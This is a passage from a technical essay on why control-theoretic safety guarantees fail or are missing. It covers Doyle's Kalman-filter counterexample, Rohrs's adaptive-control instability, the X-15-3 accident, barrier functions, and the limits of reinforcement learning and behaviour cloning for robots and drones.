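so $L$ stays outside a circle of radius one around $-1$. If the motor delivers $m$ times the commanded action, the loop reaches the edge only where $L = -1/m$. The real negative numbers outside the circle are those at or below $-2$, so this can happen only if $m \le \tfrac12$. The regulator therefore tolerates any increase in gain and any reduction to no less than half. A pure phase error matters only where $|L| = 1$, and there the circle keeps $L$ at least 60 degrees away from $-1$. The cart's regulator has a phase margin of 72 degrees, enough to tolerate a delay of just under 0.7 seconds.

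Many machines cannot measure every state. A camera may give position but not velocity, for example. The usual remedy is an estimator, which runs a copy of the model alongside the machine and corrects it when the predicted and actual measurements differ. The *Kalman filter* chooses the best correction for given noise strengths. If the model is exact, a regulator that uses the Kalman filter's estimates is stable and optimal. Engineers did not know whether the combination kept any guaranteed margins until John Doyle showed in 1978 that it does not. His example has two states and measures only the first:

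$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + n.$$

Here $w$ is random noise of strength $\sigma$ and $n$ is measurement noise of strength one. The cost is $q(x_1 + x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller multiplies the sum of the two estimates by $-\kappa$, and the optimal filter corrects each estimate by $\eta$ times the prediction error, where

$$\kappa = 2 + \sqrt{4 + q}, \qquad \eta = 2 + \sqrt{4 + \sigma}.$$

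Now suppose that the motor delivers $m$ times the command while the filter still assumes that it delivers the command exactly. The constant term of the closed loop's characteristic polynomial is $1 + (1 - m)\kappa\eta$, and stability requires it to be positive, so

$$m < 1 + \frac{1}{\kappa\eta}.$$

Both $\kappa$ and $\eta$ are at least 4, so no choice of $q$ and $\sigma$ gives a loop that tolerates a motor 6.25% too strong. With $q = \sigma = 10{,}000$, a motor 0.01% too strong makes the loop unstable.

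| Design for Doyle's system, with $q = 1$ | Tolerated motor strength, relative to the model | Tolerated phase lag | Tolerated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states measured | 0.47 and above | 62° | 0.27 s |
| Kalman filter, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.92 to 1.056 | 9° | 0.13 s |
| Kalman filter, retuned | 0.52 to 6.0 | 51° | 0.25 s |

For the last row, the designer designs the filter as if the noise entered only through the motor and were a million times stronger. The filter then relies more on the measurements and less on the model. It is no longer optimal for the real noise, but the loop regains most of the regulator's margins. This repair doesn't work for every machine, so designers have to calculate the margins of each design. The safety proof for model predictive control also assumes that the state is measured exactly. If an estimator supplies the state, the proof applies only with a bound on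 the estimation error.

### Adaptive controllers and the dynamics left out

An *adaptive controller* adjusts its own gains while it runs, usually to make the machine's output follow that of a reference model. By 1980 several researchers had proved that such controllers were stable from every starting state. *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1982) pointed out that all these proofs assumed the designer knew the machine's relative degree. This is the number of times one must differentiate the output before the command appears. Real machines have fast dynamics that the model omits, such as the lag of a motor or the flexing of an arm, and these usually increase the relative degree.

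In their example, the designer believes that the machine obeys $\dot y = -y + 2u$. The real machine has an extra lag between the command and its effect, which settles about fifteen times faster than $y$ does. With $r$ for the reference signal and $y_m$ for the output of the reference model, the controller is

$$u = k_r\, r + k_y\, y, \qquad \dot k_r = r\,(y_m - y), \qquad \dot k_y = y\,(y_m - y).$$

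The strength of the feedback is $K = -k_y$. In the designer's equation, the loop is stable for any fixed $K$ above $-\tfrac12$. With the extra lag, it is unstable once $K$ exceeds about 17. The stability proof gives the designer no reason to keep $K$ below that value.

Rohrs and colleagues made the loop unstable in simulation by adding a sine wave at 16.1 radians per second to the reference signal. At that frequency the machine's response lagged by half a cycle (180 degrees), so corrections that should have reduced the error increased it. At 8 radians per second the lag was 133 degrees, and the loop stayed stable even with a slightly larger wave.

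A constant sensor offset can make the loop unstable even without a reference signal. With $r = 0$ and $y_m = 0$, the adaptation law reduces to $\dot K = y^2$, so $K$ can never decrease. The offset keeps the measured $y$ from settling at zero, so $K$ rises until it passes 17 and the loop becomes unstable. The output looks settled for most of that time. Rohrs and colleagues report an offset of three millionths in their run, which is hard to reconcile with these equations. By my calculation, $K$ would rise with an offset that small, but the loop would take about 25 million years to become unstable, compared with two hours for an offset of one.

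In *Adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics* (1982), Rohrs concluded that none of the algorithms studied could "be used with confidence in a practical control system design". Anderson, in *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (2005), agrees that practitioners had reason to distrust adaptive control. He describes Rohrs's counterexample as an attempt to disqualify every adaptive algorithm, but argues that explanations and remedies can restore confidence. Rohrs later co-wrote *A Practical Robustness Theorem for Adaptive Control* (1985) with Stein and Åström.

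A common remedy is to cap the gains. In the example with a constant sensor offset, any cap comfortably below 17 prevents the slow drift from making the loop unstable. But to choose the cap, the designer needs to know something about the fast dynamics that the original proof left out.

### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that the US Air Force and NASA flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, the X-15-3, had an adaptive flight control system called the MH-96. On 15 November 1967, the X-15-3 broke up during its descent, killing the pilot, Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that this was the only aerospace flight accident in which a vehicle with adaptive flight control lost its crew.

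Nobody had proved the MH-96 stable, so no stability theorem failed in this accident. Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, call the early work on adaptive flight control "the brave period", when engineers would "develop an idea, hack a system and make flight tests". The MH-96 kept its gains as high as possible. It lowered them when it detected oscillations in its output at the frequencies where instability was likely, and raised them otherwise.

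Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* traces the accident to an electrical fault. A minute after launch, the motor of an experimental probe began arcing and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required environmental tests of the probe, because it was not considered flight-critical. Adams reported malfunction lights and lost the pitch and roll dampers, while ground control kept saying the flight looked good. The aircraft drifted sideways, spun for three turns and came out in an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 entered a *limit cycle*, a self-sustaining oscillation that drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate of 26 degrees per second. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after that.

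Barshi and colleagues conclude that loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and they think disengaging it when Adams switched to manual control would probably have prevented the oscillation. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The adaptive controller therefore contributed to the aircraft's destruction but did not start the chain of failures.

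An earlier analysis, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, gives the controller a larger role. They simulated the electrical fault as an 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface. The simulated MH-96 lost control. A modern adaptive controller, whose stability proof allows for limits on how far the surfaces can move, completed the manoeuvre. They infer that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers. I don't think the simulation supports this, because it tested one constant fault, whereas the real disturbance was electrical and affected the instruments as well as the controls. The simulation also did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from the spin.

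### Barrier functions that nobody checked

Kim argues that many safety claims based on control barrier functions leave out the hardest step, which is checking that the candidate function is valid. A *candidate* barrier function is any smooth $h$ whose non-negative set contains no forbidden state. It is *valid* only if, at every state in the claimed set, some action within the true motor limits satisfies the barrier inequality. The safety theorem requires a valid function. For an unchecked candidate, the theorem implies only that the system is safe if a safe controller exists.

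The exponential barrier for the cart shows what the check involves. In its general form, with a tuning constant $a > 0$, it requires

$$u \ \ge\ -2a\,v - a^2 p \quad \text{on the set where } p \ge 0 \text{ and } v \ge -a\,p.$$

In this set, a cart approaching at speed $|v|$ can be no closer to the wall than $|v|/a$, and at that distance the condition requires braking of $a|v|$. If the designer caps the approach speed at $v_{\max}$ and the motor's limit is 1 m/s², the barrier is valid exactly when $a\,v_{\max} \le 1$. With a cap of 2 m/s, $a$ can be at most 0.5, so a cart moving towards the wall at 2 m/s must be at least 4 metres away, twice its stopping distance. With $a = 1$, the version given earlier, the same cart can be as close as 2 metres, where the condition requires braking of 2 m/s². The motor can't brake that hard, so the quadratic program has no solution and the controller is undefined.

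Kim also objects to the systems that researchers test. A system is *passively safe* if it stays in the safe set when the controller does nothing. A robot whose velocity the controller sets directly is passively safe among fixed obstacles, since a zero command makes it stand still. So is a robot arm if the model assumes that its joints follow velocity commands exactly. Kim describes papers that state a theorem for general machines, take the distance to an obstacle as $h$, and then test only a passively safe robot. The robot that stopped behind the disc in the previous section is also passively safe, so its avoiding the disc is not evidence that a machine with momentum would avoid it.

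Kim's simulations show how misleading such tests can be. A robot crossed a 10-by-10-metre area with ten round obstacles, using a naive rule that only checked that its predicted position in the next step or two was outside the obstacles. When the controller set velocity directly, the robot never collided in 100 trials, and neither did a three-jointed arm. When the controller could set only the acceleration, up to 5 m/s², the robot collided in 87% to 93% of trials, depending on its speed limit.

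Barrier functions did better on the same accelerating robot, but only when tuned cautiously. No trials ended in a collision at any tested speed limit with both gains at 1 or 2, but between 50% and 82% did with both at 5.

Even a robot that can stop instantly loses passive safety when obstacles move, because an obstacle can run into it. A proof then needs a bound on the obstacles' speed. Kim explains the error clearly but doesn't count the published papers that make these mistakes, so we can't tell from the critique how common they are.

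### Putting the error inside the theorem

Control theorists do not have to assume that a model is exact. *Robust control* proves a property for every machine within a stated distance of the model. Take the machine from Rohrs's example, but with a fixed feedback gain $K$. Suppose that bench tests show that the neglected lag changes the response at frequency $\omega$ by a fraction $\Delta$ of size at most $0.131\,\omega$, which is true of the actual lag. The small-gain theorem guarantees stability if

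$$|T(i\omega)|\,|\Delta(i\omega)| < 1 \ \text{ at every } \omega, \qquad T(i\omega) = \frac{2K}{i\omega + 1 + 2K}.$$

The product is always less than $0.262K$, so any positive $K$ up to 3.8 is safe. The true limit is 17. The guaranteed limit is lower because it must hold for every stable lag within the bound on $\Delta$, including some far worse than the real one. More detailed tests would give a tighter bound and allow a larger $K$.

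*Input-to-state stability*, which Eduardo Sontag introduced in 1989, does something similar for nonlinear systems with disturbances. A system has this property if

$$\|x(t)\| \ \le\ \beta\big(\|x(0)\|,\, t\big) + \gamma\Big(\max_{s \le t} \|d(s)\|\Big),$$

where $\beta$ shrinks to zero as time passes and $\gamma$ grows from zero with the size of the disturbance. The effect of the start fades, and a small disturbance can cause only a small lasting error.

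The cart's Lyapunov function gives such a bound. With $u = -e - v$ and no motor limit,

$$\dot V = -e^2 - v^2 + (e + 2v)\,d \ \le\ -\|x\|^2 + \sqrt5\,\|x\|\,|d|,$$

so $V$ falls whenever $\|x\|$ is greater than $\sqrt5\,|d|$. It follows that the lasting error is at most about 3.6 times the largest push. For a slope of 0.05 m/s² the bound is 18 centimetres, although the cart in fact comes to rest 5 centimetres from its goal. A designer could use the bound to decide how far from the wall to put the goal.

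A system that converges without disturbances can still diverge under a constant one. The Ahmadi–Krstic–Parrilo system, $\dot x = -x + xy$ and $\dot y = -y$, converges to the origin from every starting point. If a constant disturbance of 1.1 is added to $\dot y$, then $y$ settles at 1.1, $\dot x$ approaches $0.1x$, and $x$ grows without limit unless it starts at zero.

Robust proofs still depend on choosing the right bound on model error. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, point out that a bound chosen to avoid excessive caution may be too tight to cover the real robot. In their framework, the robot checks the bound during operation. It compares its motion with the model's prediction, estimates the model error at each state, and takes the computed safe action earlier if the observations cast doubt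 on the bound.

One of their results says how long a successful check remains good. Suppose that the model error at the current state is inside the bound by a margin $\mu$. Let $L_d$ and $L_D$ limit how quickly the error and the bound can change from one state to another, and let $C$ limit how fast the state can move. Then the error stays inside the bound for at least

$$\Delta t = \frac{\mu}{(L_d + L_D)\,C}$$

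seconds. The check therefore has assumptions of its own, but they are weaker than knowing the error everywhere in advance.

Fisac and colleagues tested the method on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. They switched on a fan, a disturbance the quadrotor had not met before. Without the online check, the quadrotor could hit the ground even with a robust safety controller. With the check, it detected that the model no longer matched its motion and stayed out of the affected region.

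Monitoring helps only if the fault shows up early enough to respond. Suppose the cart's brakes have weakened to 0.8 m/s² and it first brakes 8 metres from the wall, at 4 m/s. The monitor may detect the fault at once, but the cart still hits the wall at 1.8 m/s. A brief brake test at 12 metres would have revealed the fault while there was still room to stop.

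## Why does reinforcement learning not produce such guarantees?

Each proof so far started from equations of motion with stated error bounds. Reinforcement learning needs neither, which makes it attractive for walking robots and racing drones, whose equations are hard to analyse. But a high score in training doesn't guarantee that a policy is safe or will reach its goal, and some of the reasons would remain even if training always found the best possible policy.

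### A good average can include disasters

A guarantee covers every starting state in $X_0$ and every disturbance in $W$. Reinforcement learning maximises an average over both. In the notation of Vernade and colleagues, training draws each starting state $x_0$ from a distribution $p_0$ and looks for the policy $\pi$ with the largest

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_0 \sim p_0}\big[V^\pi(x_0)\big],$$

where the *value function* $V^\pi(x_0)$ is the expected discounted reward from $x_0$. A starting state that $p_0$ never produces has no effect on this number, however badly the policy does there.

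Suppose the cart receives a penalty of one point for every second before it reaches its goal and 100 points for hitting the wall. A cautious policy always takes six seconds and never hits the wall. A faster one takes four seconds but hits the wall in 1% of runs because of a gust. The fast policy's average penalty is about $4 + 0.01 \times 100 = 5$ points, compared with 6 for the cautious policy, so training is working correctly when it prefers the fast one.

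A larger penalty makes crashes rarer without ruling them out. Suppose the designer lets training choose a safety margin of $m$ metres, each metre adds half a second to the trip, and the chance of a crash is $e^{-5m}$. With a crash penalty of $C$, the average cost due to the margin is

$$0.5\,m + C\,e^{-5m},$$

which is smallest when the crash probability is $0.1/C$. A penalty of 100 gives one crash in 1,000 runs, and a penalty of 1,000 gives one in 10,000. If gusts have no hard limit, no finite penalty gives zero. If they do have a limit, a large enough penalty can make the best policy safe, but someone then has to know the limit and show that training found that policy.

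### Discounting can make the best policy unstable

Discounting later rewards by the factor $\gamma$ keeps infinite sums finite and makes learning easier, but the optimal policy may then let the state grow forever.

Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, give a one-dimensional example that comes from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. The next state is

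$$x^+ = 2x + u,$$

and each step costs $x^2 + u^2$. With no control the state doubles at every step, but $u = -2x$ would bring it to zero at once, so the system is easy to stabilise.

The best policy can be worked out by hand. The discounted cost-to-go has the form $Px^2$, so the controller picks the $u$ that minimises $x^2 + u^2 + \gamma P(2x+u)^2$. With $q = \gamma P$, the result is

$$u = -\frac{2q}{1+q}\,x, \qquad x^+ = \frac{2}{1+q}\,x, \qquad q^2 + (1 - 5\gamma)\,q - \gamma = 0.$$

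The state shrinks only if $q > 1$. The positive root of the quadratic equals one at $\gamma = 1/3$ and increases with $\gamma$, so the optimal policy is stable only for discount factors above 1/3.

At $\gamma = 0.25$, $q$ is about 0.64 and the policy is $u = -0.78x$. The closed loop multiplies the state by about 1.22 at each step, so a state that starts at 1 reaches about 53 after 20 steps. The discounted cost stays small because a cost ten steps ahead is weighted by only about a millionth. From $x = 1$, this policy has a discounted cost of 2.56. The regulator designed without discounting, $u = -1.62x$, brings the state to zero but has a discounted cost of 3.75. More trials wouldn't make the learned policy stable, because the unstable policy is the exact optimum for the discounted cost.

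The threshold of 1/3 is specific to this system and cost, and other thresholds can exceed the discount factor of about 0.99 that practitioners often use. For $x^+ = 1.005x + u$ with a cost of $0.00001x^2 + u^2$, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.993. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal policy lets the state double about every 370 steps, because correcting a slow drift takes effort now and the benefit comes late.

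Raising the discount factor $\gamma$ doesn't always improve stability at first. *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025) gives a two-state system whose optimal policy is stable for $\gamma$ below 0.02, unstable from 0.02 to 0.12, and stable again above that. The system settles without control, and at $\gamma = 0$ the optimal controller does nothing. With a slightly larger $\gamma$ the controller begins to act, and its actions destabilise the system.

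There are also positive results. Postoyan and colleagues proved that, under conditions on the system and its cost, the optimal policy for a general nonlinear system is stable in a weaker sense. Roughly, for any bounded set of starting states and any small region around the goal, the policy brings the state from the set into the region if the discount factor is close enough to one. *Stabilization with discounted optimal control* (Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues, 2016) gives conditions for convergence to the goal itself. *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves local exponential stability when the designer builds the cost from a control-Lyapunov function. For systems with random noise, *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Moldenhauer, Nešić and colleagues, 2025) proves recurrence, meaning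 the state keeps coming back to a region but may leave it in between.

A designer who must keep a low discount factor can also give up a little optimality for stability. In the one-dimensional example at $\gamma = 0.25$, the policy $u = -1.1x$ shrinks the state by 10% at each step and has a cost of 2.77, only 8% more than the unstable optimum. De Brusse and colleagues give methods for finding such policies in linear systems. All these theorems apply to optimal or nearly optimal policies, so a designer would still have to show that a trained network is close enough to optimal.

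### A limit on expected cost

The usual way to add safety to reinforcement learning is a *constrained Markov decision process*. Besides the reward $r_t$, each step has a non-negative cost $c_t$, for example one for touching an obstacle and zero otherwise. The designer sets a limit $d$ and asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d.$$

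The cost limit applies to the average over runs. Suppose a robot finishes 99% of its runs with a cost of zero and the other 1% with a cost of 1,000. Its expected cost is 10, which is within the limit of 25 that *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) gives as an example from a standard benchmark. A robot with a cost of exactly 10 in every run also satisfies that limit, so the constraint does not distinguish between them, even if a cost of 10 means scratched paint and a cost of 1,000 means an injured person.

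Discounting weakens the constraint further. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision at step 500 counts as 0.0066. A policy that is certain to collide once, at step 500, therefore satisfies a limit of 0.01.

A strict enough limit on expected discounted cost does bound the probability of failure. *Towards Safe Continuing Task Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Chamon and Paternain, 2021) defines safety as staying in the safe set at all times with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and relates it to a discounted constraint over a finite horizon. Any violation by step $T$ adds at least $\gamma^T$ to the discounted cost, so if the expected cost is at most $\delta\gamma^T$, the chance of a violation by step $T$ is at most $\delta$. For $\gamma = 0.99$, $T = 1{,}000$ and $\delta = 1\%$, the limit would have to be about 0.0000004. That would allow a collision on the first step in at most about one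 run in two million, a rate that is very hard to check by sampling.

Setting $d = 0$ makes the constraint match what the designer wants, at least for starts drawn from $p_0$, because a non-negative cost can average zero only if it is zero in practically every run. Wagner and colleagues tested how close training comes to this. They set the limit to zero for ten existing algorithms and compared them with their own, SB-TRPO, on simulated tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark. The table gives results for four of the eleven algorithms after 20 million training steps. Runs with a violation count as zero in the average reward.

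| Algorithm | Runs without a violation, Car Circle | Runs without a violation, Point Goal | Runs without a violation, Car Goal | Average reward, Point Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 99% | 68% | 66% | 1.6 |
| C-TRPO | 97% | 88% | 89% | −2.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 86% | 47% | 45% | 1.3 |
| FOCOPS | 96% | 34% | 27% | 2.2 |

In the Goal tasks, where a robot has to reach targets among hazards, SB-TRPO still had a violation in about a third of its runs. C-TRPO had fewer, but its reward was negative, so it avoided hazards largely by failing at the task. Wagner and colleagues prove that an idealised version of SB-TRPO converges to zero cost when a zero-cost policy exists, but the proof assumes finitely many states and exact calculations. Neither assumption holds in the benchmark, where the states are continuous and the algorithm estimates its updates from samples.

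Part of the difficulty is that violations become rarer as the policy improves, which leaves fewer examples to learn from. The common *Lagrangian* methods also subtract $\lambda$ times the cost from the reward, and raise the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost is above the limit. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) explains that this weight reacts late, so the policy swings between unsafe and overly cautious behaviour and can stay in violation for long periods. With a limit of zero, the cost can never fall below the limit, so $\lambda$ never comes down. If $\lambda$ starts too low, the policy is unsafe for a long time, and if it climbs too high, the policy stays overly cautious.

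In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) replace expected cost with a function closer to the safe sets of control theory. They distinguish states that break no rule now from states from which the policy will never break one, as braking distance does for the cart. For a deterministic system and policy, the function is zero exactly on the second set. On an emergency-braking problem, the learned policy was safe from every state they tested and came within about 1% of optimal performance on average. But the algorithm learns the function from data and uses a small positive threshold instead of zero. The theorem about the exact function doesn't cover the learned one.

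### An approximate value function is a poor certificate

The regulator's cost-to-go is also its Lyapunov function, and many reinforcement learning algorithms train a network to estimate a value function. It is tempting to use that network as a certificate. If $V$ is the exact discounted cost-to-go of a policy and $\ell(x)$ is the cost of the current step, then $V(x) = \ell(x) + \gamma V(x^+)$, and so

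$$V(x^+) - V(x) = \frac{(1-\gamma)\,V(x) - \ell(x)}{\gamma}.$$

Even the exact $V$ therefore decreases only where the current cost exceeds $(1-\gamma)V(x)$. In the example with $\gamma = 0.25$, the current cost is $1.61x^2$, which is less than $(1-\gamma)V(x) = 1.92x^2$, so $V$ increases at every step.

Where the exact function does decrease, a small error in the network can hide the decrease. Suppose a robot receives a penalty of one for each step until it reaches its goal, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. From 1,000 steps away, the exact cost-to-go is 99.996, and moving one step closer lowers it by only 0.00004. A network with an error of 0.001, which is very accurate by ordinary standards, could therefore output a higher value after the robot moves towards its goal.

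The error also varies across states. Training adjusts the network to satisfy the equation $V(x) = \ell(x) + \gamma V(x^+)$ at states in the data, which mostly come from the policy's own runs. A policy that has learned to stay away from the wall produces little data about fast approaches to it, so the network has to extrapolate in the states that matter most for a safety proof.

Satisfying the equation everywhere would still not be enough, because it can have more than one solution. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves that, for discounted linear-quadratic problems in continuous time, at most one solution gives a stable closed loop. The same is true in the discrete example without discounting, where $q^2 - 4q - 1 = 0$ has the roots 4.24 and −0.24. The first root gives the regulator, while the second gives $u = 0.62x$, which multiplies the state by 2.62 at every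 step. The negative root is easy to reject because a sum of squares can't be negative, but a learner has no such simple check when rewards can be positive or negative.

Long and colleagues use the value function as a starting point instead. They add a second network to correct it and relax Lyapunov's condition, so that the sum of the two has to fall only on a weighted average over several steps. This suits a pendulum with a weak motor, which must swing away from the upright position before it can get there. The condition held at all 10,000 sampled states for three trained pendulum policies, and at all 1,000,000 for two policies on a cart with a pole. They excluded a small ball around the goal because trained policies often settle near the goal rather than at it. A third cart-pole policy failed to stabilise the system from some starts. A proof would also have to cover the states between the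 samples, and Long and colleagues write that such networks are still hard to verify with existing tools.

### Learning from failure, in a simulator

A learner that knows nothing about the wall can find out about it only by hitting it or by getting the information some other way. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, state more generally that nobody can certify a policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Their method learns on the real machine and tests each new policy against many sampled models that fit the data so far. It assumes a prior model with a known error bound, and at least one policy that is safe for every model within that bound. These assumptions are close to those of robust control. Under them, with high probability, the expected cost stays below its limit in every training episode. The guarantee does not cover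 individual runs within an episode.

Most robot learners avoid the danger by training in simulation, where a crash does no damage. Training then optimises the policy's average score under the simulator's physics, but the real robot has different friction, motor delays and sensor errors. *Domain randomisation* reduces the effect of this gap by varying such quantities from run to run, so that the policy has to cope with many simulated robots. The range of variation resembles the disturbance set $W$ of a robust proof, but the policy only has to do well on average over that range, and the real robot may lie outside it. *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control* (2025) notes that randomisation also makes policies conservative, trading performance for robustness.

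A designer can't predict from the range of randomisation alone how well a policy will transfer to real hardware. *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025) compares racing drones trained only to beat an opponent with drones rewarded for progress along the track. Both used the same simulator, randomisation, policy structure and hardware, but the policies trained to win transferred to real flight more reliably.

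Engineers can also correct for the gap while the robot runs. *PACE* (2026) adds a *disturbance observer* to a learned walking policy. The observer compares the robot's motion with a nominal model and treats the whole difference as a disturbance at the joints. It then compensates for the disturbance and passes its estimate of it to the policy.

### Small disturbances in the worst order

Random variation can miss failures that a deliberate search finds. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a second policy, the adversary, to make a walking four-legged robot fall. The robot, ANYmal, weighs about 50 kilograms. In a first simulated test on flat ground, the adversary could push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons along each axis. Four standard tests with random pushes of the same size caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the adversary made the robot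 fall every time.

They then attacked a much stronger controller, which a winning team had used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a robot competition in tunnels and caves. The adversary could change the commanded speed by up to 0.5 m/s, add an error of up to three degrees to the robot's estimate of its orientation, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. It could change each of these only gradually. No single kind of disturbance made the simulated robot fall, but any two together did. Combining orientation errors with changing commands also made the real robot fall on flat ground, though the test stopped automatically before it landed. The robot stayed up when the orientation error was limited to two degrees.

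An error of three degrees is realistic, since Shi and colleagues measured peaks of nearly that size while the robot walked indoors on a flat floor. The exact sequence that causes a fall is unlikely to arise by chance, which explains why the controller rarely failed in the field. But because such a sequence exists, a guarantee for all disturbances within these limits would be false.

The adversary's reward affected which failures it found. When Shi and colleagues rewarded it only for lowering the walking policy's reward, it made the robot walk badly but not fall. Most of the walking reward measured things like speed tracking and joint effort, so a fall lowered the score less than persistent bad walking. People also rarely found the weakness. Of 100 volunteers with a robotics background, who each had five minutes to attack the simpler controller with joysticks, three made the robot fall.

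Shi and colleagues retrained the stronger controller with adversarial disturbances in 5% of cases. A new adversary then failed to topple it, even with orientation errors of up to five degrees, and the controller's speed tracking hardly changed. This is an improvement, but a better adversary might still succeed. Both controllers they attacked were learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model-based controller would have stayed upright.

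Later work has extended these attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tests simulated ANYmal controllers with an adversary whose reward is the negative of the controller's. That reward failed to cause falls in Shi and colleagues' work, so the paper's scores mainly measure lost performance. *Keep on Going* (2025) trains humanoid robots against an adversary that disturbs both the policy's observations and its commands. Constant attacks made the policies too conservative, so the adversary learns to attack only at critical moments.

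Many robustness comparisons still use random disturbances. *Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) reports that its learned controller for a six-legged robot withstood larger random disturbances in simulation than other learned controllers and model predictive control. Such tests are useful for ranking controllers under ordinary pushes, but the 1,000 trials without a fall show how little they can reveal about the worst case.

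### Why engineers use these policies anyway

For some tasks, most clearly drone racing, learned policies perform better than any controller with a proof. The usual optimal-control approach first plans a path and then tracks it, so after a disturbance the drone keeps following the plan even when a different line would be faster. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (2023) compared reinforcement learning with optimal control on a racing drone and also raced it against three human pilots. Reinforcement learning won, mainly because it could optimise progress through the gates directly, without a planned path. *Race to Recovery* (2026), which reviews work on cars and drones, concludes that reinforcement learning is the strongest demonstrated approach at the limit of handling, ahead of expert humans and the best model predictive control.

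Recent races support this. In April 2025, teams raced autonomous drones in a 100-by-30-metre hall in Abu Dhabi, through 11 gates with 1.5-metre-wide openings and without an external positioning system. The drone described in *MonoRace* (2026) won the time trial and the knockout races against human pilots, but came third in the four-drone race because it had no way to avoid collisions. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes drones that trained together in simulation to race near others, then raced a human pilot without further training on the real track. *On Your Own* (2025) also reports races between autonomous drones and people, but still lists safety and the transfer from simulator to robot among the open problems.

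The advantage is smaller in ordinary flight. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) found that earlier comparisons had favoured reinforcement learning. Researchers had often trained the learned policy on the test task and given it the upcoming path, while the hand-designed controller kept gains hand-tuned for hovering. Kunapuli and colleagues gave both controllers the same objective, kind of flights and information about the path. The hand-designed *geometric controller* has only eight gains to tune, and its structure resembles backstepping.

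With these changes the two performed about equally in most tests. The learned policy recovered faster from a large initial error, so it did better in agile flight. The geometric controller ended closer to the target and did better in slow flight. To get the learned policy to settle near the target at all, Kunapuli and colleagues had to tighten the position tolerance in its reward in stages during training, from 0.8 to 0.1. The learned policy's convergence therefore depended on tuning the reward, while a geometric controller's convergence follows from its structure.

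The case for learning is different for walking robots. *CTBC* (2025) describes one learned policy that took the two-legged robot Cassie up real stairs without cameras, and another that trained in 20 minutes of simulation and then worked on a real robot without adjustment. A model-based walking controller has to predict when and how each foot will touch the ground, and it performs worse when those predictions are wrong. *PACE* points out that a foot contact acts like a sudden step in the disturbance, which the guarantees of classical disturbance theory don't necessarily cover. On rough ground, a model-based controller may therefore have no valid proof either, in which case an engineer has to choose between it and a learned policy based on test results.

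## Why does learning from demonstration not produce such guarantees?

An engineer who trains a policy from demonstrations doesn't have to write a reward, so there is no crash penalty or discount factor to get wrong. In behaviour cloning, training looks for the policy $\pi$ with the smallest average error

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim d^*}\big[\ell(x, \pi)\big],$$

where $\ell$ measures the difference between the policy's command and the expert's at state $x$, and $d^*$ is the distribution of states that the expert visited. This is ordinary supervised learning, which works well when new inputs resemble the training data. But a cloned policy's own errors cause the distribution shift described earlier, so the states it meets stop resembling that data.

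### A perfect copy that hits the wall

Even a policy with no training error can fail. Let $e = p - 1$ again be the cart's position relative to its goal, and suppose a skilled driver follows the rule $u = -2e - 3v$, which converges. Suppose also that every recording starts with the cart rolling towards the goal at a speed equal to its distance from it, for example half a metre away at 0.5 m/s. Under the driver's rule, the cart then keeps $v = -e$ all the way to the goal, and the command always equals $e$. Every policy of the form

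$$u = a\,e + (a - 1)\,v$$

gives exactly the same commands on these recordings. The driver's rule has $a = -2$, but no number of further recordings of this kind would reveal that.

The closed loop has eigenvalues $-1$ and $a$, so it converges only if $a$ is negative. The simplest policy that fits the demonstrations is $u = e$, with $a = 1$, which ignores velocity. If the cart starts half a metre from the goal at exactly 0.5 m/s, this policy stops it at the goal. If it starts at 0.51 m/s, it rolls past the goal and hits the wall after 5.3 seconds, at about 1 m/s. The driver would have stopped it at the goal from either start.

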